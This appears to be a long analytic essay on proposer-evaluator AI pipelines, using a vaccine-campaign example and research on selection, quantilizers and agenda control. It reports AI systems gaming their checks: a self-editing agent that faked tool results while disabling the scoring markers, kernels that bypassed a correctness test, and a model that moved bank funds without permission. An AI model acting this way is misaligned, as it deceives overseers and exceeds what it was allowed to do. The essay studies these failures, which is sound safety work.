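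In the advisory version, the critics and the official share this influence. Suppose the proposer writes 10,000 plans and the critics discard all but the 40 that are Pareto-optimal. That narrows the options by about 8 bits. The official's choice among the remaining 40 adds just over 5 bits, although her choice may determine how much money the authority spends.

### The total shift

Researchers usually summarise the effect of selection with the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each plan that the pipeline might choose, take the logarithm of the factor by which selection changed its probability, then average over the pipeline's choices. Many papers gave the result for best-of-N as

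ln N − (N − 1)/N

This follows from the approximation above. The average of ln(N × *u*ᴺ⁻¹) is ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln *u*, which is −1/N for the winning draft. With 16 drafts, the formula gives about 1.84 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 2.6 bits. That is less than the 4 bits needed to identify one of 16 drafts, because the winner is usually somewhat worse than the best plan the proposer could have written.

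Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. The divergence can't exceed ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, but the formula's value grows without limit as you draw more samples. A proposer that only ever wrote the school plan or the pharmacy plan would behave like this, because further drafts would make no difference once the evaluator had seen both.

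The formula is nearly exact when repeats are rare. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is 480δ for 16 drafts. A long plan will almost never come out twice word for word, so the error looks negligible when we measure the change in the plan's wording. But the authority cares about the campaign, and plans with different wording can send the same vans to the same clinics. If we count those plans as the same, repeats could be common, and selection may be changing the campaign by much less than 1.84 nats.

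They also proved that the best of N drafts beats a single fresh draft at most N/(N + 1) of the time when the evaluator that picked the best draft also judges the comparison. For 16 drafts that is 16/17, or 94%, because the fresh draft has at least a 1 in 17 chance of being the best of all 17.

### Limiting the evaluator on purpose

Jessica Taylor, a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a system called a quantilizer around a limit of this kind. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, explains that a system that maximises expected utility can reach unintended solutions when its utility function leaves out something its operators care about. For example, a system whose task is to win money on the stock market might cause a crash along the way because its utility function doesn't penalise one.

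A quantilizer ranks the options and chooses at random from the top fraction *q* instead of always taking the best one, keeping the relative probabilities the proposer gave them. This multiplies the probability of each plan in that fraction by 1/*q* and reduces the rest to zero. If *q* is one sixteenth, the largest factor is 16, the same as for the best of 16 drafts, but the two methods treat plans below the very top differently.

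| Plan's rank among all possible drafts | Factor, best of 16 | Factor, quantilizer with *q* = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.0005 | 0 |
| 90th percentile | 3.3 | 0 |
| 95th percentile | 7.4 | 16 |
| 99th percentile | 13.8 | 16 |
| Very top | 16 | 16 |

The limit also applies to harms that nobody measured. If the proposer's drafts waste an average of ten doses in a way the critics don't detect, the chosen plan will waste at most 160 on average under either method. A search through every possible plan has no such limit, because it might choose a plan that the proposer would write once in a billion drafts and that scores well because it wastes doses.

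The single-round pipeline gets much of a quantilizer's protection simply because it considers few drafts. The protection is weaker the more often the proposer writes harmful drafts. A factor of 16 is tolerable if one draft in a million would do serious harm, but it is enough to make harm the usual result if one in ten would. The limit also applies to excellent plans that the proposer rarely writes, so the added safety means the authority misses some opportunities.

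### A better evaluator or a better proposer

Suppose the scores of the proposer's drafts under the authority's formula are normally distributed with a mean of 6,000 and a standard deviation of 800. The best of 16 drafts would then score on average about 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, or about 7,400, which is also what the mobile clinics scored.

Now suppose the authority buys a better proposer whose average is 2 standard deviations higher. A single draft from it would score 7,600 on average, so it would beat the old pipeline with no selection at all. The best of 16 from the new proposer would average about 9,000. To reach that with the old proposer, the authority would need around 7,000 drafts. Even four billion drafts would take the old proposer only 6.3 standard deviations above its mean. (That would be a score of about 11,000, which is impossible with 10,000 doses, so the normal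 curve must fail before then.)

This supports the reader who thought selection added little, but only compared with picking a plan at random. If someone reversed the sign of the formula, the pipeline would choose the worst of the 16 drafts, and the average result would fall by more than 3.5 standard deviations, which is a bigger change than the new proposer makes. The evaluator may therefore add less than a good proposer does and still determine whether the authority gets a good or bad campaign from the same drafts.

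The gain from selection is also proportional to how much the drafts vary. If the proposer wrote 16 very similar plans, with a standard deviation of 80 instead of 800, choosing the best would add only about 140 points.

All of this assumes that the scores are right. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, asked how well any method can do if it samples from a fixed model and scores the samples with an imperfect reward model, which is a learned evaluator. They found that the answer depends on coverage, or how often the proposer already writes the good answers. They measure this by imagining an ideal selector and calculating

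*C* = average of (how often the selector picks an answer ÷ how often the proposer writes it)

taken over the answers that the selector picks. A high *C* means poor coverage. If the ideal selector picks evenly from the top sixteenth of drafts, *C* is 16. If it picks from the top one in 400, *C* is 400. They then prove that, for any method, there are cases in which its result falls short of the ideal selector's by at least

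¼ × √(*C* × ε²)

where ε² is the average squared error of the scores on the proposer's ordinary drafts. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the typical error is 0.1. The shortfall is then at least 0.1 when *C* is 16, and at least 0.5 when *C* is 400. The bound grows because rare plans hardly affect the average error. A critic can be accurate on the plans it usually sees and badly wrong about the one in 400 that would have been best, and extra sampling doesn't correct the critic.

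More sampling can even make the results worse. Huang and colleagues tested best-of-N on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with a reward model choosing among answers from several base models. As the number of samples grew, accuracy first rose above that of the base model and then fell, while the reward model's scores for the chosen answers were high. Earlier work had found similar declines, including a 2022 study by Gao and co-authors on over-optimising reward models. In the GSM8K test, then, more selection gave the evaluator more influence over the answers, but past a certain point it made them worse. (Working systems have exploited flaws in their evaluators in other ways too.)

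Huang and colleagues also designed a method that limits how strongly it favours answers the base model rarely gives. It is more elaborate than a quantilizer but uses a similar idea, and they proved that its performance doesn't decline as the number of samples grows. In the GSM8K test, its reward model scores stopped rising after a certain point, and its accuracy didn't fall.

### Ten rounds of 16

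The evaluator can affect the result far more over several rounds than in one. In the iterated version, suppose the proposer writes 16 plans, the evaluator picks one, and the proposer writes 16 variations on the winner. After ten rounds, the evaluator has compared 160 drafts. Each choice can make a particular next step up to 16 times as likely as random selection would, so ten choices can make a particular path of winners up to 16¹⁰, or 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion), times as likely. A single round of 160 drafts uses the same number of plans but can make a plan at most 160 times as likely.

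To see where the difference comes from, suppose an excellent vaccine plan needs ten features, such as evening opening at pharmacies and a cold store north of the river, and the proposer independently includes each one in a quarter of its drafts. About one draft in a million has all ten, so the chance of finding such a plan in a single round of 160 drafts is 0.015%. Now suppose the 160 drafts are split into ten rounds of 16, and each round is used to find one missing feature while keeping those already found. Each round has a 99% chance of producing a draft with the missing feature, so all ten rounds succeed about 90% of the time.

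This works only if the critics score partial improvements higher. If the cold store is useless until the other nine features are in place, adding it won't raise a plan's score, so selection won't favour keeping it and later rounds will have nothing to build on. The proposer also has to preserve what made the last winning plan good, because ten rounds add little if it starts afresh each time.

The reader who objected that 32 bits was too little similarly suggested that people compare proposals two at a time and give feedback on which was better, instead of choosing once among four billion. After four billion proposals, they would have supplied two billion bits. The vaccine pipeline needs only 128 drafts, in eight rounds of 16, to allow for 32 bits of selection.

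Choosing repeatedly also helps within a single answer. Beirami and colleagues discuss blockwise best-of-n, in which an evaluator picks the best continuation after each block of text. They report that it generally achieves a trade-off between reward and divergence similar to that of ordinary best-of-n, with a tenth as many samples at each choice.

In the iterated version, the critics' comments give the evaluator more influence. A score shows little more than that a plan is weak, but a comment such as "there is no cold store north of the river" can change every draft in the next round. The trillion-fold limit covers only the effect of picking winners and assumes that the proposer's way of revising them stays the same. Comments change how it revises them, so the evaluator could have more influence than the limit allows.

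It is hard to argue that the evaluator contributes only a few bits, at least if its scores reward partial progress. It can contribute even more in the closed-loop version, because the pipeline can repeat the whole process each week for the rest of the campaign.

### When selection changes the proposer

Joint training removes the limit in a different way. Suppose that after each campaign, training makes the proposer write each kind of plan as often as the best-of-16 procedure would have chosen it. After one campaign, a single draft from the new proposer is as good as the best of 16 from the original. After two campaigns it is as good as the best of 256, and after three, the best of 4,096. Selection within a campaign can still make a plan at most 16 times as likely as it was under the current proposer, but because earlier selections have already changed that proposer, there is no fixed limit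 relative to the original one.

Developers already do something like this. Beirami and colleagues mention that Meta used best-of-n outputs to fine-tune Llama 2, and that several groups have since trained models to imitate best-of-n directly. In practice, training copies the selected outputs imperfectly, so the numbers wouldn't grow as neatly as 16, 256, 4,096.

Developers often restrain such training by penalising the model for moving away from its starting point. A common objective is

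average score − β × divergence from the original model

The best solution multiplies each plan's probability by *e*^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If β is 0.1 and one plan scores one point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by about 22,000. The size of the penalty, rather than the number of drafts in each campaign, therefore now determines how far the proposer can move.

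This makes the evaluator's influence easy to underestimate. After hundreds of campaigns, the proposer may write almost only plans that the evaluator scores highly. The 16 drafts would then have similar scores, and choosing one at random would work nearly as well as choosing the best. The evaluator's past choices would have shaped every draft, but someone who examined only the latest campaign might conclude that it hardly mattered.

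### A sole proposer can steer the choice

So far the proposer has written its plans without trying to influence which one wins. Economists have also studied proposers that have preferences of their own. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models a public body, such as a school board, that asks voters to approve its budget. The board, as agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible, knows what the voters want, and is the only one who can propose a budget. Voters can accept its proposal or fall back on the status quo.

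We can adapt the model to the vaccine campaign. Describe each plan by the share of the budget it spends on mobile clinics, in percentage points above or below the share that the evaluator thinks best. The evaluator's ideal is 0. If it rejects the proposal, the authority repeats last year's plan, which is at −4. Suppose the proposer aims for a plan at 10. The evaluator would reject that, because 10 is further from 0 than −4 is. But it will accept anything closer than last year's plan, so the proposer offers a plan just under 4. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that voters say yes when they are indifferent, which would make the result exactly 4.)

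The evaluator has applied its own criterion correctly but still ends up nearly as far from its ideal as it began. It has some influence, since the result would have been 10 without it. Asking for 16 drafts from the same proposer might not help, because the proposer could put all 16 near 4 or add 15 that are obviously worse. The factor-N limit doesn't reveal the problem, since it compares the chosen plan with the proposer's own drafts.

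A worse fallback gives the proposer more power. If the alternative is no vaccination campaign, and the evaluator puts that at −30, it will accept the proposer's ideal of 10. If the fallback were last year's plan and that plan were at −1, the proposer could get no further than just under 1. In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters can be better off when the board may impose some tax without asking them, because the board can then no longer threaten them with no service. They suggested testing the model in Oregon, where a school district's fallback depended on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year. The health authority could similarly gain influence over the pipeline by keeping a decent plan of its own in reserve.

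To steer results this way and keep them near 4, a proposer would have to aim at a target of its own, predict roughly what the evaluator will accept, and hold back drafts that the evaluator would rate higher. A proposer that is merely biased would not do this. Suppose it tends to write plans around 10, with a standard deviation of 3, regardless of what the evaluator will accept. Only about 2% of its drafts would beat last year's plan, so even with 16 drafts the evaluator would reject all of them 69% of the time. Joint training would gradually move such a proposer towards 0, because the drafts closest to 0 would win.

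Romer and Rosenthal attribute the setter's power to the lack of competing proposals. If a second proposer aims for −10 and the first offers 3.9, the second can win with −3.8, which it prefers to 3.9. The first can answer with 3.7, and so on until both offers are close to 0. But if the second proposer aims for 6, it has no reason to answer 3.9 with an offer nearer to 0, which would be worse for both proposers. Two copies of one model with the same aim would have no reason to compete either, unless each also aimed to get its own plan chosen. Making the parts sufficiently independent of one another is itself a problem.

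Repeated proposals can give a sole proposer even more power when several critics vote. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) studies an agenda setter who makes a series of proposals, each put to a vote against whatever the voters last approved. It proves that she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point, even though the voters are sophisticated and she can't commit herself to later proposals. The result requires a condition on preferences called manipulability, which holds when the range of possible policies is rich enough, as it can be when voters are dividing a budget.

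The three vaccine critics who voted in a circle would be easy to steer like this, at least if they judge each pair as it comes. Suppose the school plan is the current favourite and the proposer prefers pharmacies, which would lose a direct vote against schools. The proposer can first offer mobile clinics, which beat schools, and then pharmacies, which beat clinics, so the critics end up choosing pharmacies.

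A fixed scoring formula prevents this. If the pipeline replaces the current plan only when a new one scores higher, no series of offers can move it from the school plan to a lower-scoring one, such as the pharmacy plan when *a* = 20 and *b* = 1.

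## Which criterion the loop ends up pursuing

A fixed scoring formula is only as accurate as the critics' estimates, so a plan can score well because one of those estimates is wrong.

Suppose the critic that estimates reach counts appointment slots and assumes that nearly all of them will fill. The proposer mostly writes school plans, but one draft in 20 keeps the pharmacies open all night. The critic credits that plan with 9,900 people, although so few patients would come at three in the morning that it would vaccinate only 8,100. If the plan uses 70% of the budget and puts 100 doses at risk, its score with *a* = 20 and *b* = 1 is

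9,900 − (20 × 70) − 100 = 8,400

With the correct figure for reach, it would have been 6,600. Assume the critic is right about the other plans.

| Plan | Share of drafts | Score | Score with reach estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schools | 60% | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Mobile clinics | 35% | 7,400 | 7,400 |
| All-night pharmacies | 5% | 8,400 | 6,600 |

Three criteria now favour three different plans. The proposer's habits, meaning what it tends to write regardless of the scores, favour schools. The computed objective, the score the evaluator assigns, favours the all-night pharmacies. The intended objective, what the authority wanted the formula to measure, favours mobile clinics. The effective objective is the criterion that best predicts what the pipeline brings about, and here it depends on how many drafts the evaluator is given.

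| Number of drafts | Chooses schools | Chooses mobile clinics | Chooses all-night pharmacies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 5% |
| 4 | 13% | 68% | 19% |
| 16 | 0% | 44% | 56% |
| 160 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A single draft reflects the proposer's tendencies. With four drafts, the intended objective predicts the choice best, because the drafts usually include a mobile-clinic plan and seldom include the flawed one. With 16, the computed objective predicts the choice best. When scored correctly, the plan chosen from 16 averages about 6,950 points, against 7,240 for a single draft, so the authority would do better on average to adopt the first draft it received.

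No part of this pipeline is trying to fool the evaluator. The proposer writes all-night plans as often as it would without scoring, and the evaluator picks them because they score highest. A proposer that knew about the flaw and aimed for high scores could put night slots in every draft. We therefore need to find out both which criterion a working loop's results follow and whether any part of the loop aims at that criterion.

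### Programs that score programs

Mathematics provides the clearest working examples because a program can often check the candidates. Google DeepMind (2023) introduced FunSearch, which pairs a language model that writes code with an automated evaluator that rejects wrong ideas. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, describes the method in *Nature*. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) lists FunSearch's results, including better rules for packing items into bins and record-breaking cap sets, which are collections of grid points with no three in a line.

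FunSearch evolved a single function of up to 20 lines and needed millions of samples from a language model. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, evolves whole files of up to hundreds of lines and needs only thousands of samples. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. In each generation, a language model receives some of the better-scoring programs and writes altered versions of them. The evaluator, usually a program that the user supplies, runs each version and scores it numerically. The best versions become the parents of the next generation. This is the vaccine pipeline run repeatedly, with programs in place of plans.

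Most of the programs in Georgiev and colleagues' experiments were search methods rather than answers. Each got a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and was scored on the best answer it found. AlphaEvolve's outer search therefore selected inner searches, much as training does when it produces a mesa-optimizer. Here the inner searches are code that anyone can open, although Georgiev and colleagues found them hard to interpret.

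*The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the target of such a system as

*p*\* = arg max *V*(*p*)

The loop searches for the program *p* that the evaluator *V* scores highest. The intended objective affects the result only through whoever writes *V*, so a high score is good evidence that *p* meets that objective only if *V* is reliable. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), which used AlphaEvolve on three problems, therefore leaves the mathematician to build tests whose scores "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics".

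Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. It matched the best known answer in most of them, beat it in several and fell short in others. They also saw a "cheating phenomenon", in which high scores came from flaws in the set-up. Some flaws arose because the evaluator checked a condition only approximately. For example, a problem might require a function to be positive everywhere, while the evaluator tests it only at selected points. A function that dips below zero between those points satisfies the computed objective but not the intended one. Other flaws arose when the set-up relied on answers from cheap, unreliable language models, which is more worrying for a pipeline whose critics are language models.

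A gap between the two objectives can be deliberate. In one problem, the aim was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. The obvious score is the number that touch, but it doesn't reflect how close the others are to touching. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between the cylinders, and the search was faster and more successful.

For some results, the mathematicians could directly test the gap between the score and their goal. They looked for small Kakeya sets, which contain a line in every direction, in grids whose size depends on a prime number. The evaluator could test only a finite list of primes, but they wanted a construction that works for infinitely many. So they gave promising constructions to a second AI system, Deep Think, which tried to derive a formula for the size of the set. They then compared the formula with the sizes they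 had computed. In one case a third system, AlphaProof, turned the argument into a proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions the proofs were too hard for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians checked them by hand. None of these checks was part of the score, so the loop had not selected constructions for passing them.

### What the proposer still contributes

Two runs with the same evaluator can end far apart, so the computed objective alone does not determine the result. In one AlphaEvolve experiment, the task was to find small Nikodym sets, which are sets of points in a *q* × *q* grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out on the order of *q* log *q* of the grid's *q*² points. Georgiev and colleagues then ran the experiment again and mentioned in the prompt that one could leave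 out about *q*^(3/2) points. AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a constant multiple of that number, and later matched it to leading order.

For *q* = 10,201, and ignoring constants, one set leaves out about 94,000 points and the other about a million. The score rewarded smaller sets in both runs, but one sentence in the prompt determined which set the search found.

They report the same pattern more generally. Experts in a problem always got much better results than other users, and AlphaEvolve made the most of the advice it received while keeping the gist of it. The choice of model mattered too. On an easy problem, a cheap model beat the published record for a few dollars, though it needed about twice as many calls as an expensive one. On the Nikodym problem, the cheap model never reached the most elaborate constructions.

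So the computed objective is a reliable guide to which way a loop moves, but not to where it stops. For the vaccine pipeline, the official's prompt may matter as much as the formula, at least if she knows something about vaccination campaigns that the proposer uses only if someone mentions it.

### Speed-ups that came from the test

Fast software is harder to check than a set of grid points. In February 2025 the company Sakana AI presented its AI CUDA Engineer, which converts programs written with PyTorch, a machine-learning library, into CUDA kernels. These are small routines that run on Nvidia's graphics chips. An evolutionary loop then searches for faster kernels. Sakana reported that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the PyTorch originals.

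The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that an outside user examined the kernels and found a memory flaw in the test code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that other people failed to reproduce the speed-ups, and that Sakana then acknowledged the flaw and said that combining evolutionary search with language models can find ways to trick the test.

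Sakana intended to find kernels that were fast and correct. In the affected cases the correctness check failed to run, so the computed objective was speed alone, which nobody had chosen. A kernel can be extremely fast if it doesn't have to give the right answer.

Other exploits are harder to classify. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revised set of tests for generated GPU code, lists several. Some submissions did no work and could still pass because of how the test reused memory. Others called existing library routines instead of containing a new kernel. A library call gives correct results, so whether it counts as cheating depends on whether the designers wanted fast code or newly written code, which they may not have decided.

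To see the gap between the two objectives, you need a second measure that the loop can't use for selection. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses one to analyse thousands of runs from three frontier models in five configurations. The agents improve GPU kernels and other algorithms using a measure that takes little compute, while the researchers score the same code on more realistic tasks that they hold back. They count a run as reward hacking if the score on the agents' measure improves while performance on the realistic tasks stays the same or gets worse.

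### A loop that rewrites its own software

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies selection to the proposer's own software. The system consists of coding agents, each made of a language model with frozen weights and code that defines the model's tools and workflow. In each iteration, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents that score well and have few descendants. That agent reads the records of its test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to create a new agent. The system tests the new agent and archives it if it can still edit code.

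After 80 iterations, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved, all of them real software repairs, had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run, performance on Polyglot, a benchmark covering several programming languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Zhang and colleagues wanted better programming in general, so they tested the winner of each run on the other run's benchmark.

| Agent selected on | Gain on SWE-bench | Gain on Polyglot |
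|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench | 30 points | 14.7 points |
| Polyglot | 4.5 points | 16.5 points |

They take these results as evidence that the agents' skill improved generally. That seems right for the agent selected on SWE-bench, which gained nearly as much on Polyglot as the agent selected on Polyglot did. But the agent selected on Polyglot gained far less on SWE-bench. Its effective objective may have been closer to "solve Polyglot tasks" than to "program well". The gap could also come from differences between the benchmarks, since SWE-bench repairs often involve several files.

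In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues set the system to fix a language model that sometimes wrote out the results of tools it had never run. The score ranged from 0 to 2 and was based on special markers that the software recorded whenever the model really used a tool. Over 150 iterations, one agent reached 1.67 legitimately. Another reached a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it still produced false tool results. Its code no longer recorded the markers used for scoring, although the instructions said not to change them.

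The evaluator was flawed because it depended on records that the candidate produced. The vaccine authority would make the same mistake if it judged a closed-loop pipeline by attendance figures that the executors could edit.

### A tournament of model judges

Most plans can't be run and timed. Google's AI co-scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, proposes scientific hypotheses and ranks them with language models. The judges compare hypotheses in pairs, sometimes after a simulated debate, and the results give each hypothesis an Elo rating, as in chess. If one hypothesis is rated *d* points above another, the system expects it to win a comparison with probability

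1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A hypothesis rated 200 points above another is expected to beat it about 76% of the time. The system uses these ratings to help decide which hypotheses to develop further, so the objective it computes is success with these judges.

Ratings of this kind rose as the system spent more time on a problem, but that shows only that the judges preferred later hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues therefore looked for outside measures. On difficult science questions with known answers, higher-rated answers were more often correct, so the ratings did track something beyond the judges' preferences. On a small set of research problems, specialists preferred the system's output to that of other models, and some of its suggestions held up in laboratory experiments.

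How well it tracks the very best hypotheses is less clear. Unlike an exam question, a new hypothesis may have no known answer. The proof by Huang and colleagues implies that accuracy on typical candidates doesn't guarantee accuracy on rare ones.

If a tournament compared every pair of plans equally often, the three vaccine critics whose votes formed a cycle would leave all three plans with about the same Elo rating. Elo always produces ratings, so having them isn't evidence that the critics had a consistent preference.

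The closed-loop version has its own outside measure, which is whether patients turn up. In week two the monitors would report empty night slots to the proposer, which may then stop suggesting night opening. But if the critic still scores drafts by counting slots, any new draft with night opening will win. Feedback from the world brings the computed objective closer to the intended one only if it reaches the evaluator, which here is the critic.

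### Pursuing a score without further training

We don't yet know whether the proposer in any of these examples was aiming at the score. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) showed that frozen weights don't prevent a model from learning to do so during the loop. The models' outputs affected the world, and their later prompts contained the results. In one simulation, a model repeatedly rewrote social media posts to attract more engagement, with its earlier posts in view. Both the engagement and the toxicity of the posts rose. In other tests, a model that met an error during a task looked for another way to finish it, and sometimes broke constraints it had respected before. For example, if a bank payment failed for lack of funds, the model might move money from another account without permission.

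The model's weights stayed the same throughout. The pressure came from the prompt, which included what the model had tried and how well it had worked. Testing the model on single questions would have missed the effect.

The iterated vaccine pipeline gives its proposer this kind of prompt. If the all-night plan scored highest, a capable model may work out that the critic gives higher scores to plans with more slots, and add more of them. It would then be aiming at the score, as it was asked to, at least for the length of the campaign. In the advisory and single-round versions, the proposer never sees a score, so it could aim at one only by guessing how the evaluator works or by reading the formula in its prompt.

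In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues hid the functions that checked for false tool results while agents were editing themselves, because exploits were more common when the agents could read them. This is some evidence that the agents did not stumble on high scores only by chance. If they had, seeing the scoring code should have made little difference. Yet the agent with the perfect score arose while the functions were hidden, and the comments in its code describe the change as a switch to a more structured record format. You can't tell from the code alone whether the change was an exploit or careless tidying-up.

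### Turner's argument about graders

In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued against building any agent that aims at an evaluator's score. He considered systems in which an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them. Suppose the designers want diamonds, and they train the actor to seek high ratings from a grader that estimates how many diamonds a plan would produce. If the training works perfectly, the actor will pursue high ratings rather than diamonds. It then has a reason to look for plans that the grader overrates, and such plans almost certainly exist for a capable actor in a complex world.

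Turner illustrated this with two imaginary children. One cares about doing whatever his mother would judge to be hard work, and the other cares about working hard. Only the first child's mother has to worry that her son is studying her for weaknesses. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against actors as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident that even a somewhat smarter grader would fail. He advised against trying to repair the design by adding more graders, though Drexler recommends something close to that.

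Turner limited the argument to actors that mainly pursue the rating. It doesn't cover every use of ratings in training, since rewarding a system when it touches a diamond may produce a system that likes diamonds. It also doesn't cover a person who thinks of a few plans, rates them by gut feeling and picks the best, because that person isn't trying to find the plan that would feel best.

In an exchange below the essay, the researcher Rohin Shah accepted much of this but thought the alternative had the same problem in another form, because every approach selects plans strongly for something that may differ slightly from what people wanted. The mother's child might come to value difficulty, and so enrol in harder and harder courses and get worse and worse marks. A system rewarded by mistake for a picture of diamonds might come to value pictures. Shah also argued that a grader doesn't have to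 be perfect, only good enough that this particular actor can't exploit it, and that it could inspect the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan.

Another participant answered that direct values need one thing to go right but the grader design needs two, because the actor has to acquire the intended motive and the grader has to withstand the actor. Shah replied that both difficulties arise because people find it hard to judge what a capable system produces, so solving that problem would help with both designs. By the end they agreed that neither design was obviously better, though the other participant still thought direct values more promising. Shah thought graders had one advantage because people who don't yet know what they want can have the grader favour plans that help them find out.

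Another commenter thought the argument conflated two claims about people. The first, that people do what some part of their brain rates as a good idea, is nearly a tautology. The second, that they choose actions *in order to* get the good rating, is true only of hedonists. The same distinction applies to the vaccine pipeline. Every automated version carries out the plan with the highest score, but a version looks for ways to raise the score only if it has a part that does this.

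### When the proposer doesn't care about the grade

If the single-round proposer is indifferent to how its plans are graded, it isn't searching for the critic's mistakes, so Turner's argument doesn't apply to it as it stands.

The pipeline can still find them. Picking the highest of several imperfect estimates favours overestimates. Shah made the related point that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because safety then depends on where those plans came from. In the opening example, the authority ended up with an all-night plan 56% of the time when the proposer was indifferent.

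The proposer's indifference to its score matters most for rare mistakes. Suppose some bizarre plan would fool all three critics, and an indifferent proposer would write it once in a million drafts. With 16 drafts, the pipeline would hardly ever choose it. A proposer that aims for a high score and can predict how the critics will score a plan could write that plan every time.

Extra critics also help more against a proposer that is indifferent to the grade than against one that aims at it. A critic that compares opening hours with last year's attendance would catch most of the all-night plans from an indifferent proposer. A proposer that aims at the grade would look for plans that also get past the new critic, which is why Turner doesn't rely on adding critics.

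### From selection to aiming

Joint training could turn an indifferent proposer into one that cares. Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, analyse this step in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). They treat an AI's behaviour as the product of many cognitive patterns, which are computations inside the model that make some actions more likely and others less likely. Training gives more influence to the patterns that led to the selected behaviour, so they predict a system's motives by asking which patterns would lead to behaviour that training selects.

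Selection by score favours several very different motives. One is wanting a high score for its own sake. Another is wanting something else in the long run and treating being selected as a means to it. A collection of narrower habits can do equally well if together they produce high-scoring behaviour, even though none of them concerns the score. The motives that the developers intended also gain influence, but they lose it wherever the scoring is wrong and another motive scores higher.

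Applied to hundreds of vaccine campaigns with the flawed critic, the model allows for at least three kinds of jointly trained proposer. One aims for high scores, another aims to keep the authority using it and has learned that high scores help, and a third favors all-night pharmacies for their own sake. All three fill their plans with night slots and receive the same scores, so selection can't distinguish between them. Mallen and Shlegeris think other influences help determine which motive the proposer ends up with, such as how simple a motive is for training to find and what the proposer had already learned from earlier training on human writing.

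A system selected for a score may therefore come to aim at that score, but it doesn't have to, which is compatible with Drexler's claim that reward needn't become something a system tries to collect. If the proposer's weights are frozen, the pipeline's own selections can't have trained it to pursue scores, but its training before the authority bought it may have done so.

The authority could test what the proposer is pursuing by repairing the critic, so that it counts patients instead of slots, and telling the proposer about the repair. A proposer that pursues high scores should drop the night slots in its next draft. One that favors all-night pharmacies for their own sake should keep including night slots until further training removes that preference. A proposer that aims to stay in use is harder to identify, because it would also drop the night slots. The authority would have to look for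 other signs, such as plans that make next year's campaign depend on the same proposer even when that adds nothing to the score.

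## Whether the whole adapts as one agent

Repairing the critic and reading the proposer's next draft tests only one part of the pipeline. The authority could test every part this way and still not know whether the parts together behave as one agent, just as you can interview everyone in a firm without learning what the firm will do. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whole systems, but these tests don't all lead to the same conclusion about the vaccine pipeline.

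### Predicting the campaign from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett treated agency as a question of how best to predict something. Under the physical stance, you predict a thing from its makeup and the laws of physics. Under the intentional stance, you treat it "as if it were a rational agent", attribute beliefs and desires to it, and work out what such an agent would do. Calling something an agent is justified to the extent that it helps you predict what the thing will do. It doesn't help with a falling stone, because you can't work out that the stone will follow a parabola from a desire to reach the ground.

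Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. Starting from even odds, they calculate

P(agent | behaviour) = *G* / (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the probability of the observed behaviour averaged over many possible agents, and *D* is the same average over many possible devices.

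They tested it on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured a device by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to a balloon, the odds favoured an agent by about 940 to one. Another triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away. It still counted as an agent, because the balloon was so hard to reach that even a clumsy route was difficult to explain as a series of reflexes. In one run, the triangle abandoned one balloon for another. It counted as an agent only when the calculation allowed agents to change their goals, as the official in Drexler's design can.

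A system can do well on this test without searching. Orseau and colleagues mention the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which picks strong moves without looking ahead. Describing the network as a device would take a huge list of weights, while describing it as an agent that "wants to win at Go" takes a few words.

Suppose an observer watches the vaccine vans but knows nothing about the software. If the refrigerated truck breaks down in the closed-loop version, the observer could predict from the goal alone that the stored doses will reach patients somehow. In the single-round version, that prediction would fail unless the plan happened to cover breakdowns, and the observer should instead assume that the executors follow written instructions. The intentional stance is therefore more useful for the closed-loop version. However, the goal that gives the best predictions may not be the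 authority's. With the flawed critic and 160 drafts, the observer should expect all-night pharmacies, which also follows from the effective objective.

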